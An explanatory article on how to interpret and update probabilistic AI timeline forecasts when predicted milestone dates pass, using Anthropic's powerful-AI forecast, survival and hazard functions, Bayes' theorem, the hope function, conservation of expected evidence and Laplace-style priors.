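# When predicted AI milestones do not arrive: updating on missed dates and refuting probabilistic timelines

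## What a probabilistic timeline claims

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated milestone, such as doing AI research without human help. Careful forecasters spread probability over many possible dates and reserve some for the possibility that the milestone never arrives, so a timeline is, strictly speaking, a probability distribution. The dates in these forecasts have begun to arrive, and it is not obvious what to conclude when one passes without the milestone, an observation known as non-arrival. Non-arrival does not falsify a forecast that gave the milestone a 50% chance of arriving by that date, but a forecast that no missed date could count against claims little.

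In March 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in a summary of its AI policy advice to the White House that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The company defines powerful AI as systems that can match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use every interface available to a person at a computer, reason through a task on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and machinery through digital connections.

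That sounds like a prediction that it will probably happen. But the submission itself, which Anthropic (2025) sent to the Office of Science and Technology Policy on 6 March, says that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and "could" is compatible with almost any probability above zero. The summary credits the forecast to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. His October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, had said only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might also take much longer. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic wrote "possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". The submission also states without qualification that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029.

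Ryan Greenblatt compared most of these wordings in *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, published by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. He read "we expect" as a probability above 50% and "could" as something like 25% or more. For the sake of argument he settled on about 50%, though his own forecast was about 6%. The reading affects how much a missed date counts against the forecaster. If the forecaster meant 25%, a miss was three times as likely as arrival and is no cause for criticism. If they meant 50%, the two were equally likely. If "will emerge" had its ordinary English meaning, say 90%, a miss had only a one-in-ten chance and the forecaster should explain it.

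In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei gave a 90% chance of powerful AI within ten years, and a little later 95 or 99%. He gave about 50% for one to two years, "maybe more like one to three". He called 2026 or 2027 a hunch and said that he would not be surprised to be off by a year or two. A 50% chance over a window that may run to early 2029 implies a lower chance by early 2027, so on these figures a miss at that date should not surprise him much. His essays of the same year are less precise. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) wrote that powerful AI could be one or two years away but could also be considerably further off, and that he did not mean to convey "certainty or even likelihood". By June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) had made the forecast conditional, saying that powerful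 AI is likely if the scaling laws, the regularities by which more computing power yields more capable systems, hold for another year or two. These differences need not be evasion, but anyone who wants to score the forecast must first decide which statement to use.

### Targets, scenarios, single dates and distributions

Some dates are targets, which state what a party wants to bring about, rather than forecasts. In the submission, Anthropic urged the government to consider a goal of 50 additional gigawatts of power for the AI industry by 2027. If that goal is missed, a policy has failed, but nobody has made a wrong prediction. OpenAI's date of March 2028 for automated AI research is harder to classify. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, presented it as an internal goal and added that the company might be quite wrong about the date. Greenblatt could not tell how much of it was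 prediction and how much was ambition. A missed target still gives some information about what a firm believed, because firms seldom plan around goals they think are hopeless, but it gives less than a missed forecast does.

A scenario describes one concrete sequence of events, which its author need not find likely. Greenblatt wrote one to show what Anthropic's date would require. He compressed *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, to about 60% of its length and worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027, an outcome he thought very improbable. Even when an author believes a scenario, parts of it will turn out wrong, because each added event can only lower the probability of the whole story.

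A single date doesn't show how much the speaker has committed to. Free Press Journal's *'All Humans Will Be Permanently Unemployable'* reports an interview in which Tao Lin, a researcher at Anthropic, gave his personal forecast for "broadly superhuman" AI as about 1.3 years, or roughly the end of 2027. He could mean that the odds are even by then or that this is the most likely time, and the difference can move a headline date by decades. In 2023 the research project AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. According to a 2024 survey of timelines by Convergence Analysis, their aggregate answer was a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Both "AI by 2027" and "AI by 2047" are honest summaries of that belief if the percentage is given with the date.

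The forum post *AI Risk timelines* (2026) argues that headlines should give the date by which the predicted event has a 10% chance of happening, because people should prepare for a catastrophe well before its chance reaches 50%. The post put that date at 2026, based on its reading of the forecasting sites. The advice may be sound for preparation. But a reader who mistakes the 10% date for the median will think the forecast failed if the event has not happened by then, even though the forecaster gave that outcome a 90% chance.

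A full distribution removes the ambiguity because it gives the probability of arrival by any date, but forecasters usually publish only a few points from one. Greenblatt, for instance, said that if progress kept up with his compressed scenario through June 2026, he would put the probability that powerful AI had arrived at roughly 15% by early 2027, 25% by around mid-2028, and 50% by the beginning of 2031.

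### Median, mode and mean

Suppose that at the start of 2026 someone states the following timeline for some milestone. The figures are invented.

| Period | Chance of arrival in the period | Chance of no arrival by its end | Chance of arrival in the period, if none before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10% | 90% | 10% |
| 2027 | 20% | 70% | 22% |
| 2028 | 15% | 55% | 21% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% | 18% |
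| 2030 | 8% | 37% | 18% |
| 2031–2035 | 15% | 22% | 41% over five years |
| 2036–2045 | 10% | 12% | 45% over ten years |
| After 2045, or never | 12% | – | – |

The mode is the most likely single year, here 2027. The median is the date by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. That chance is 45% by the end of 2028 and 55% by the end of 2029, so the median falls in the middle of 2029. The mean is the average arrival date, weighted by probability. This forecast has no mean because it includes some chance that the milestone never arrives, and "never" cannot be averaged with dates. Averaging only over arrivals up to 2045 gives a mean in 2030. The three measures differ because the distribution is cut off on the left at the present and has a long tail on the right.

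Scenario writers have to choose a year, and the most likely one is the natural choice. In the table, 2027 is twice as probable as 2029, even though the median falls in 2029. *AI 2027* is a real example of a scenario set this way, with a title year earlier than its forecasters' medians. This doesn't mean they expected the milestone by the end of 2027. In the table's invented figures, the forecaster gives a 70% chance from the outset that the milestone will not have arrived by the end of the most likely year.

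### The same claims in symbols

A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a probability. If A is the claim that powerful AI arrives by early 2027, Greenblatt's credence is P(A) = 0.06.

Let T be the date the milestone arrives. The survival function, S(t) = P(T > t), is the probability that the milestone has not arrived by time t. The third column of the table gives its values, such as S(end of 2027) = 0.70.

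The hazard rate h(t) is the chance of arrival per unit of time at t, given no arrival before t. In continuous time h(t) = f(t)/S(t), where f is the probability density of T. In whole years, the hazard is the chance of arrival in a year divided by the chance that the milestone has not arrived when the year begins. For 2028 that is 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21.

Bayes' theorem tells a forecaster how to revise a credence in a hypothesis H on learning evidence E:

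P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose someone cannot decide between Anthropic's forecast, read as 50%, and Greenblatt's 6%, and gives each a credence of one half. Then early 2027 passes without powerful AI. That outcome had probability 0.50 under Anthropic's forecast and 0.94 under Greenblatt's, so P(E) is the average of the two, 0.72, and the credence in Anthropic's forecast falls to 0.50 × 0.50 / 0.72, about 0.35. The size of the drop depends on what probability Anthropic meant by its wording. The credence would fall only to 0.44 if Anthropic had meant 25%, but to about 0.10 if it had meant 90%.

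### Much later, or never

The forecast would break down without the 12% in the last row of the table. If that 12% were spread across the earlier rows, arrival by the end of 2045 would be certain. A forecaster who reached the start of 2045 without seeing the milestone would then have to be sure that it would arrive within twelve months, after nineteen years in which it had not. If that year also passed without it, P(E) in Bayes' theorem would be zero, and updating would require dividing by zero. The forecaster would have to discard the distribution instead of revising it.

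Amodei told Patel that it is hard to put the probability much above 90%, even for a ten-year forecast. He set aside about 5% for upheavals such as turmoil inside several companies at once or an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories. He set aside another 5% because training works best where a machine can check the result, as in coding, and may not carry over fully to tasks such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel.

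Other forecasters put far more probability on late dates or never. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee gave "self-sufficient" AI, meaning AI that no longer needs humans, a less than 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, a median of 50 years, and a 10 or 20% chance of never arriving. By subtraction, he put another 30 to 40% on its arriving more than 50 years from now. In the same conversation, Ajeya Cotra thought the milestone more likely than not within ten years. In a tournament, superforecasters, people with strong records on short-range questions, estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe that artificial general intelligence exists. Convergence Analysis reports their median answers as 1% by 2030, 21% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The remaining 25% covers both the twenty-second century and never, and nothing that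 happens before 2100 could directly show how it splits between them.

### Four things a missed date might discredit

If powerful AI has not arrived by the start of July 2027, the deadline in Greenblatt's more precise version of Anthropic's forecast, people will say that the forecast has failed. They may mean any of four things.

People who discuss a timeline may mean its published probabilities. Anthropic's Paris statement gives two of these, saying that the milestone will arrive "possibly" by 2027 and "almost certainly" by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2027, that would be only weak evidence against "possibly", but if it still hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, that would count heavily against "almost certainly".

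Or they may mean the model behind it, the reasoning that produced the probabilities. Convergence Analysis distinguishes forecasts that use an explicit quantitative model from those that rest on judgement. A hunch counts as judgement, but it still has a basis, which in Amodei's case is the scaling laws. Greenblatt instead relies on the measured growth in the length of software tasks that AI systems can complete. The stated distribution can be wrong even when the model is sound, for instance if the trend held but the forecaster misjudged how far along it the milestone lay. The distribution can also turn out right by luck when the model is bad. Greenblatt thinks that if 2026 goes as he expects, Anthropic should reconsider which trends to extrapolate. That would revise the model, whereas a new date would revise only the distribution.

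How far to trust the same person or company next time is a separate question, and one miss at 50% is little evidence either way. The forecaster's conduct is better evidence. Greenblatt gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and says he would keep more weight on its proponents' views if they made intermediate predictions and admitted the ones that failed.

A missed early date does the least damage to the remaining thesis, that the milestone will ever come. Greenblatt gave 6% to early 2027 and still thought AI at least that capable more likely than not within ten years, so on his view even someone who believes the thesis should expect non-arrival in 2027. Lee, who takes "never" seriously, learns almost nothing about that possibility from the first year or two of waiting for his own milestone, because he didn't expect it in those years whether or not self-sufficient AI ever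 comes.

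## How one forecast changes as dates pass

When a year passes without the milestone, a forecaster must move the probability they had put on that year to the remaining possibilities, and a full distribution determines how.

### Striking out the years that have gone

Suppose someone publishes this forecast at the start of 2025, again with invented figures: 10% for arrival in 2025, 15% in 2026, 25% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 10% from 2030 to 2034, and 15% for later or never. The first three years add up to 50%, so the median is the end of 2027. Now suppose 2025 and 2026 pass without the milestone.

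Write s for the date the forecaster has reached and t for some later date. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(T > t | T > s) = P(T > t and T > s) / P(T > s)

Anything that arrives after t also arrives after s, so the numerator is simply P(T > t), and the rule becomes

P(T > t | T > s) = S(t) / S(s)

Doctors use the same rule for prognosis. *Conditional Survival* (2026), a statistics tutorial, gives the example of a patient who has survived two years and whose chance of surviving to five is S(5)/S(2).

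At the end of 2026 the forecaster's S(s) is 0.75. The chance that the milestone comes later than 2027 rises from 0.50 to 0.50/0.75, or 67%, and the chance that it comes in 2027 rises from 25% to 33%. The new median is the date at which S falls to half of 0.75, or 0.375. S is 0.50 at the end of 2027 and 0.35 at the end of 2028, so if the 15% for 2028 is spread evenly over the year, the median is five-sixths of the way through 2028, at about the end of October. The same arithmetic gives the rest of this table.

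| No arrival by the end of | Chance of arrival in the next year | Chance of arrival by the end of 2027 | Chance of "after 2034 or never" | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 (original forecast) | 10% | 50% | 15% | end of 2027 |
| 2025 | 17% | 44% | 17% | about April 2028 |
| 2026 | 33% | 33% | 20% | about October 2028 |
| 2027 | 30% | – | 30% | end of 2029 |
| 2028 | 29% | – | 43% | about September 2033 |
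| 2029 | 8% | – | 60% | none |

The probability of every remaining date rises by the same proportion. At the start of 2025 the forecaster thought 2028 one and a half times as likely as 2029, and at the start of 2028 they still do. The hazard rates don't change either. The 30% for 2028 is 0.15/0.50, which any reader could have calculated from the original forecast three years earlier. So the forecaster can move the median from the end of 2027 to the end of 2029 without changing their mind, because the original forecast already implied that median if the milestone had not arrived by the start of 2028.

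The calculation assumes that the forecaster has learned only that the milestone hasn't arrived, but in practice forecasters see new models and measurements too. It also takes the hazard rates as given, although a long wait can be evidence that they were wrong.

Two people who agree today can therefore disagree next year without either having made a mistake. *Updating on the passage of time and conditional prediction*, a 2022 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, works out how forecasts of whether an event will happen by a given date should change while nothing happens. The forecasts must fall as long as the event could happen at any moment, but how they fall depends on the hazard rate. If the hazard rate is constant and the probability of non-arrival by the deadline starts at p, it rises to p raised to the power of the fraction of the period that remains. A second forecaster might also give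 50% to arrival by the end of 2027, but with a constant hazard rate. With one of the three years left, their probability of non-arrival would be the cube root of 0.5, or 79%, and their chance of arrival would be 21%. The first forecaster would still be at 33%, because they had kept half of their 50% for the final year.

The post's example of a rising hazard is whether India would have 200 nuclear warheads by the end of 2023. India had an estimated 160 in 2021 and could only add to them gradually, so it was unlikely to reach 200 at first and became more likely to as time went on. A forecast like that should hardly move in the early months and should drop steeply near the deadline. An AI milestone that depends on several earlier steps would have a similar hazard, so a first year without it should barely lower the forecast. Modeling the hazard in detail doesn't always matter, though. The same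 post's elaborate model of whether Vladimir Putin would stay in power until August 2030, with separate terms for his age and for coups, gave almost the same curve as a constant hazard.

### How fast the median recedes

The median m is the date at which S falls to half its present value, so S(m) = S(s)/2. As s moves forward, m has to move too. Differentiating both sides with respect to s, and remembering that S falls at the rate f, gives

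f(m) × dm/ds = f(s) / 2

From the definition of the hazard rate, f(s) = h(s)S(s) and f(m) = h(m)S(m). Since S(m) is half of S(s), the survival terms cancel, and

dm/ds = h(s) / h(m)

As long as the milestone has not arrived, the forecast's median date moves later at a rate equal to the current hazard rate divided by the hazard rate at the median date. If this ratio is one, each year that passes moves the median a year later, so the wait until the median date stays the same. If the ratio is lower, the median still moves later but the wait gets shorter, while a ratio above one makes the wait longer.

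The invented forecast goes through all of these. During 2025 the median slips by only four months, because the forecaster thought arrival much less likely in that year than around the median. During 2028 it slips by three years and nine months. The original figures already implied this larger slip, so it doesn't show that the forecaster lost confidence. The median has moved into the early 2030s, where the forecaster had put only 2% on each year. By the middle of 2029 half of the remaining probability lies after 2034 or on never, and from then on the forecast gives no date for the median. In general, a forecaster who gives probability q to the milestone never arriving has no median once S(s) has fallen to 2q.

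Three standard distributions show the range of ways a forecast can change as dates pass. Under a uniform distribution, the milestone is equally likely to arrive at any moment up to some final date. The median is halfway between now and that date, so it moves half a year later for each year that passes without the milestone. Someone who in 2025 spreads their probability evenly over the next twenty years has a median of 2035. If the milestone hasn't arrived by 2035, their median becomes 2040.

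Under an exponential distribution the hazard rate is constant, so h(s) and h(m) are equal and the median moves back by exactly one year for each year that passes without the milestone. The median remaining wait is always ln 2 divided by the hazard rate, however long the forecaster has waited.

Under a Pareto distribution, the hazard is inversely proportional to the time since some starting point, h(t) = k/t, and the median time to arrival, measured from that point, is 2^(1/k) times the time already elapsed. With k = 1, the median date recedes by two years per year, so forty years into a fruitless effort the median wait is another forty. With k = 2, it recedes by about 1.4 years per year. The same mathematics underlies Lindy's law, the idea that the longer a technology has lasted, the longer it can be expected to last. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long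 detectable traces of technology persist, assumes that expected remaining life is a fixed multiple of present age and derives a power law from that. In a timeline, the law applies to the milestone's continued absence, and k is 2 if the expected further wait equals the wait so far.

### When "always twenty years away" is coherent

A forecast can coherently keep a milestone twenty years away, as in the joke about technologies that always are. Someone who gives a milestone a steady 3.4% chance of arriving each year has a median of twenty years, and will have the same median after every year in which it fails to arrive. Whether AI forecasts have really kept a fixed distance ahead is a historical question.

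But this person is also committed to a 16% chance within five years and 29% within ten. Suppose instead that a forecaster says "twenty years" in 2025 and rules out the first ten. Their hazard rate is then zero until 2035, so by the formula their median should stay at 2045 until then. If they say 2050 when asked in 2030, the passage of time can't be the reason, and they need to point to something they have learned.

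A median that stays the same number of years away is also suspicious when the forecaster claims steady progress toward the milestone. Steady progress should make the hazard rate higher at the median date than it is today, so the median should recede by less than a year per year. Both can hold only if the forecaster keeps discovering that the milestone is harder than they had thought. That can happen, but if it happens every year, the forecaster should start to allow for it.

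If a milestone has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the chance that it still hasn't arrived is one in two after twenty years, one in four after forty and one in eight after sixty. After sixty years without it, it would be odd to keep trusting the 3.4%. But someone who began with no doubt about the rate will still trust it, because updating can only redistribute probability among possibilities that the forecast included.

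A median that doesn't move needs the same scrutiny. Suppose the forecaster with the invented figures still says "end of 2027" in January 2027. Their original forecast, updated only for the milestone not having arrived yet, gives a 33% chance for that year, but they are now claiming 50%. Raising the odds from 1:2 to 1:1 requires evidence that is twice as probable if the milestone will arrive in 2027 as if it won't. Fast progress might well provide that evidence. Without it, they have failed to update, and keeping the same date for two years doesn't show that they are reliable.

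### The hope function

The dean of Raphael Falk, a geneticist at the Hebrew University, once told him that he might call between ten and eleven. Falk spent the hour putting bottles of fruit flies to sleep and examining them, and the flies would wake up and escape if he was interrupted. By half past ten he thought it less likely that the dean would call at all, but he was increasingly nervous about opening the next bottle. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) tells this story and shows that both reactions were justified, because as time passed without a call, the chance of getting one at all fell while the chance of getting one in the next few minutes rose.

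Their main example is a search for a letter. There is an 80% chance that an assistant put it in a desk with eight drawers, each equally likely, and a 20% chance that it is somewhere else. For n drawers and a starting probability p, after i empty drawers, Bayes' theorem gives

chance that the letter is in the desk = p(n − i) / (n − pi)

chance that it is in the next drawer = p / (n − pi)

The chance that the letter is in the desk falls from 80% to 78% after one empty drawer, 67% after four and 33% after seven. At the same points, the chance of finding it in the next drawer rises from 10% to 11%, 17% and 33%. Falk and colleagues call the first probability long-term hope and the second short-term hope.

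The invented forecast follows the same pattern for its first two years. The chance of arrival within the next year rises from 10% to 33%, while the chance of arrival by the end of 2034 falls from 85% to 80%. In January 2027 the forecaster should be less confident that the milestone is coming but more concerned with being ready for it within the year. Both figures fall after 2027, the year the forecaster had thought most likely.

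Short-term hope rises only if each failure rules out one of a limited number of places to look. The chapter also considers an absent-minded professor who forgets which drawers she has already opened, so she picks at random from all eight every time. After eight looks, both hopes have fallen: the chance that the letter is in the desk is down to about 58%, and the chance that the next look finds it has dropped from 10% to 7%. A forecast that combines a constant hazard with some chance that the milestone never arrives behaves like the professor's search. Someone who says that a breakthrough "must be due soon" because it hasn't come yet is assuming an orderly search through a finite list, and should be able to say what is on the list.

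People find this hard. Falk and colleagues gave 61 school and university students versions of the desk problem and of an equivalent problem about waiting for a late bus. Each student answered one question about long-term hope and one about short-term hope. Thirty-five saw that long-term hope falls and 27 saw that short-term hope rises, but only 12 got both right. Nobody gave a correct set of numbers. In the bus problem, there is a 60% chance that the buses are still running. If they are, one is equally likely to come in any of the six five-minute intervals before midnight. The chance that a bus comes at all falls to 5/9 after five minutes without one, 3/7 after fifteen and 1/5 after twenty-five.

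Two shortcuts accounted for 81 of the 122 answers. In 43 of them, the student left the overall probability unchanged. One wrote, "The probability that the letter is in the desk is 80%, and that's it!" In another 38, the student kept the chance for each drawer at 10% and subtracted that for each empty one, which lowers the overall probability to 70% after one drawer and 10% after seven. The researchers suspected that many students saw the probability as a property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a description of what the searcher knows. Some had also learned that coin tosses are independent and wrongly applied this to the drawers.

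Both shortcuts are easy to take with a timeline. If 2026 ends without the milestone, the first shortcut leaves the chance of arrival by the end of 2027 at 50%. The second subtracts the 25% assigned to the two years that have passed, which leaves 25%. The correct figure is 33%, because the remaining 25 points are now out of 75 instead of 100.

It helps people to picture all the possibilities at once. The researchers rewrote the problem so that the desk had ten drawers, two of them locked, and the letter was equally likely to be in any of the ten. A third of a new group of 54 gave correct answers, and in a later survey of 109 students 56% of the answers were right. But nobody in either group solved the bus problem, which came straight afterwards. The researchers attributed this to the story, because the locked drawers show where the missing 20% is and nothing in the bus problem shows where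 the missing 40% is. For a timeline, a forecaster can use a hundred slips of paper, with ten marked 2025, fifteen marked 2026 and so on, down to fifteen marked "later or never". Each year the forecaster throws away that year's slips and counts what is left.

### Conservation of expected evidence

At the start of 2025 the forecaster already knows that, two years on, they will probably have cut their 50% for arrival by the end of 2027 to 33%. It may seem that they ought to cut it now. They shouldn't, because of an identity that Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, named after a conservation law. For any hypothesis H and any possible evidence E,

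P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The right-hand side is the average of the two credences the forecaster might hold after looking, weighted by how likely each one is. That average must equal the credence they hold now. The identity is older than the name. LessWrong's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* equates it with the law of total expectation, and *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result*, on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, cites a 1983 work by Goldstein for it.

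Suppose a forecast gives a milestone a 25% chance of arriving by the end of 2026 and a 50% chance of arriving by the end of 2027. If the milestone arrives by the end of 2026, the credence in arrival by the end of 2027 rises from 50% to 100%. If it doesn't, that credence falls to 33%. The fall is smaller than the rise but more likely, so the two balance and the average stays at 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 33% = 50%.

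Lewis (2023) points out in *Rational predictions often update predictably* that this pattern is normal for events that could happen at any time, such as the death of a head of state. Tomorrow's forecast will very likely be slightly lower than today's, with a small chance that it will be much higher. Forecasters who lower their forecasts early to anticipate the decline end up overconfident. If 50% is the right figure at the start of 2025, someone who goes straight to 33% can expect a squared error of 0.28, against 0.25 for someone who stays at 50%.

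The identity also rules out counting both outcomes as support for the same view. Yudkowsky's example comes from Friedrich Spee, a priest who wrote in 1631 that accusers took a woman's fear in prison as proof that she was a witch, and took calm as proof too, since witches supposedly put on a bold front. Likewise, someone who would have counted arrival in 2026 as support for a short timeline must count non-arrival as some evidence against it, though only a little if they had given 2026 a small chance.

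None of this holds the median in place, because a median is a date and not a credence. In the example there is a 75% chance that it will move to October 2028. In the other 25% of cases the milestone has already arrived, on average in early 2026. Even if the arrival date takes the place of the median in those cases, the average over all cases comes out nearly two months later than the end of 2027. (A mean arrival date would obey the conservation law, but this forecast has none.)

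Nobody publishes a revised median for a milestone that has already arrived, so every published revision comes from a case in which the milestone had not yet arrived. In such cases, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster's median would keep moving later. To find a bias, one has to compare how far the median moved with how far the original distribution implied it would move, given the wait.

### When a predictable update is a mistake

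In 2023, Joe Carlsmith, who worked on AI risk at the funder Open Philanthropy, wrote about the opposite case, in which expected progress does arrive. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about an AI catastrophe each time a new model such as GPT-4 came out, including people who had expected the model to be about as good as it was. He had reacted the same way himself, and thought it was probably an error.

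He did not object to updates whose direction one can foresee. Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to open the newspaper, should be 99% sure that their confidence will go up. The constraint is on the average, which limits how far and how often a credence can rise. If a credence of p has a chance q of rising to x times p, that possibility alone contributes q × x × p to the average, which cannot exceed p. So q can be at most 1/x. Nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their credence in something will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

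This gives a quick check on published forecasts. Greenblatt's 6% for early 2027 would rise to about 15% if progress kept up with his compressed scenario through June 2026. Since 6% is 40% of 15%, he could consistently give that pace of progress at most a 40% chance. A forecaster who thought it more likely should have started above 6%.

Carlsmith's figures failed a similar check. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. Together these imply that he would expect to put the danger at about 8% once such systems existed. But when he imagined facing them, he expected to be much more frightened than that, so he concluded that the 5% was too low.

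Carlsmith explains this by saying that people forecast from an abstract idea of a thing and then react to the thing itself. In his example, someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be alarmingly capable. They put the chance of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which makes 18% overall. But if encountering such a model would move them to 50%, then either their overall estimate should already be 42% or the 50% would be a mistake. The calculation doesn't show which. Carlsmith generally trusts his later self, who has seen more, but he wouldn't tell a person with a fear of flying to adopt the estimate of danger they will have on the plane.

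The same conflict can arise over a deadline. Suppose the forecaster with the invented figures knows from experience that if the milestone hasn't come by January 2027, they will become discouraged and give it a 10% chance of coming by the end of that year. Their credence today that it will come by the end of 2027 should then be 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 10%, or 32.5%, but their forecast is 50%. Either today's forecast is too high or the later one will be too low, and they can find out which before 2027 comes.

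As a rule of thumb, Carlsmith thinks people should expect evidence to push them towards what they already believe. Someone who doubts that a milestone will arrive by some date should expect their doubts to grow, and if they keep becoming less doubtful, that is a warning. He takes one exception from Katja Grace. You are in a boat heading down a river, and you are 80% sure there is a waterfall two miles ahead. If there isn't one, you will see a sign saying so after the first mile. One waterfall in ten is big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. Most likely you will pass the first mile without seeing a sign and legitimately raise your estimate to 10%, even though you expect to survive. If you had gone up to 50%, either you saw something you had not expected or the 8% was wrong.

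Carlsmith does not want anyone to defend an old number for the sake of consistency. Someone asked for the probability that the next president will be a potato may say one in 10^50 and, a moment later, one in 10^40. They haven't seen ten-billion-to-one evidence in between; they never had a worked-out distribution over what they would say next. Carlsmith more than doubled his own 5% estimate soon after the report came out, though his earlier self should have given that change less than a 50% chance. He allowed that new evidence might have justified it, but he thought it quite possible that he had just been wrong, and that in such a case it is best to say so. Forecasters whose medians slip further than their own distributions implied can likewise name the news that moved them or admit that the old distribution was a bad one.

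## How non-arrival shifts belief between rival hypotheses

Someone who trusts a single distribution never learns from a long wait that its hazard rates were wrong. Most people are less certain how hard the milestone is and have several hypotheses in mind. When a date passes, they should also move belief between those hypotheses.

Suppose model A gives a 50% chance that the milestone arrives by the end of 2027, and model B gives 10%. If the year ends without it, that outcome had a probability of 0.5 under A and 0.9 under B. The likelihood ratio is the first figure divided by the second, about 0.56, and Bayes' theorem takes a simple form in odds:

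odds on A against B afterwards = odds before × likelihood ratio

After the missed date, someone who began at even odds has odds of 0.56 to 1 on A, a credence of 36%. Someone who began at 80% falls to 69%, and someone who began at 20% falls to 12%, so the three still disagree.

If the milestone does arrive by then, the ratio is 0.5/0.1, or 5, and even odds become 83% for A. Arrival would move the undecided person much further than non-arrival does. But they also thought arrival was less likely, at 30% overall, so the two possible shifts balance when weighted by their probabilities, as conservation of expected evidence requires.

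### The most a missed date can cost

If a forecast gave arrival by some date a probability of p, it gave non-arrival a probability of 1 − p. A rival can have given non-arrival a probability of at most 1, so when the date passes without arrival, the forecast's odds against any rival fall by at most a factor of 1/(1 − p). That factor is 1.1 for a forecast of 10%, 2 for 50%, 10 for 90% and 20 for 95%. The odds fall by the full factor only against a hypothesis that ruled out arrival by that date. Model A's odds against model B fall by a factor of 1.8.

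This limit still holds after several missed dates, because p is the total probability of arrival by the latest date. The invented forecast gave 50% by the end of 2027, 75% by the end of 2029 and 85% by the end of 2034, so its greatest possible loss is a factor of 2 after the first miss, 4 after the second and 6.7 after the third. If a forecaster gives a 10% chance that the milestone never arrives, the loss can't exceed a factor of 10, however long the wait.

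There is no such ceiling on how far the odds can shift against a long timeline when the milestone arrives. Suppose one forecast gives the superforecasters' 1% for 2030, on the question about Nick Bostrom, and another gives 50% for the same event. The odds between them shift against the 50% forecast by a factor of about two if the event doesn't happen, and against the 1% forecast by a factor of fifty if it does.

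A hypothesis can remain more probable than its rival even when the evidence strongly favors the rival. Suppose someone is 99% sure of a model that gave 95% to arrival by 2030, and puts the other 1% on the view that the milestone will never come. If 2030 ends without it, the evidence favors "never" by a factor of 20, but the probability of "never" rises only to 17%. Whether to reject the model outright is a separate question that depends on a threshold.

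### Laplace's rule of succession

A range of models lies between A and B. Suppose each year brings the same chance p of success, but nobody knows p. Each value from 0 to 1 is a separate hypothesis, and n years without success multiply its weight by (1 − p)^n. Ten such years divide the weight on p = 0.5 by about a thousand but reduce the weight on p = 0.01 by only about a tenth.

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed treating all values of p as equally likely at the start. After n failures the average value of p, which is also the chance of success at the next attempt, is

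∫ p(1 − p)^n dp / ∫ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. This is his rule of succession. The arithmetic is the same as if the observer had already seen one success and one failure before the real observations began.

Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, applied the rule to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for no more than a human would cost. AI research began as a field at a 1956 meeting at Dartmouth, so by the end of 2020, 64 years had passed without AGI. The rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI arriving in the next year and about a 20% chance of it arriving by the end of 2036.

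Davidson did not believe the 20% figure. The same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in the first year and 91% within ten years, though ambitious research projects almost never succeed so fast. The result also depends on the assumed length of a trial. The chance of success in the first decade is 83% with two-year trials and 99% with one-month trials.

The problem is that the rule always gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success, whether the attempt lasts a day or thirty years. Lindy's law has the same flaw when people apply it too early. Davidson imagines someone who expects a one-month-old building to stand for about another month, although anyone could have known before construction began that most buildings last far longer than two months.

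### Semi-informative priors

Davidson's remedy keeps Laplace's method of updating but lets the forecaster choose the starting point. The first-trial probability, f, is the chance of success at the first attempt. The number of virtual successes, v, sets how firmly the forecaster holds to f. After n failures, the chance of success at the next attempt is

v/(v/f + n)

Laplace's rule is the special case f = 1/2 and v = 1. A larger v makes the forecaster slower to learn. Starting from f = 1/100, a hundred failures lower the chance to 1/1,100 if v is 0.1, to 1/200 if v is 1, and to 1/110 if v is 10. Davidson found the first drop much too large and the last much too small, and preferred v between 0.5 and 1.

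His central value for f was 1/300 per calendar year. With v = 1, 65 years of failure lower the annual chance from 1/300 (0.33%) in 1956 to 1/365 (0.27%). The fall is small because anyone who began with f = 1/300 should have given 65 years of failure a probability of 299/364, or about 82%. Those years can therefore have reduced the forecast's odds relative to any rival by at most a factor of 1.2. Under Laplace's rule, the same 65 years had a probability of 1/66, so they can have reduced that rule's odds by a factor of up to 66.

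Most of the work therefore falls on the choice of f. Davidson asked what the record of comparable things would suggest:

- He listed eleven ambitious technologies that serious scientific fields had developed, with a median completion time of 75 years. After allowing for the failures missing from such a list, he took 25% within a century as a cautious estimate for AGI, which corresponds to f = 1/300.
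- Developments that transform work and society are so rare that he thought f should be below 1/130.
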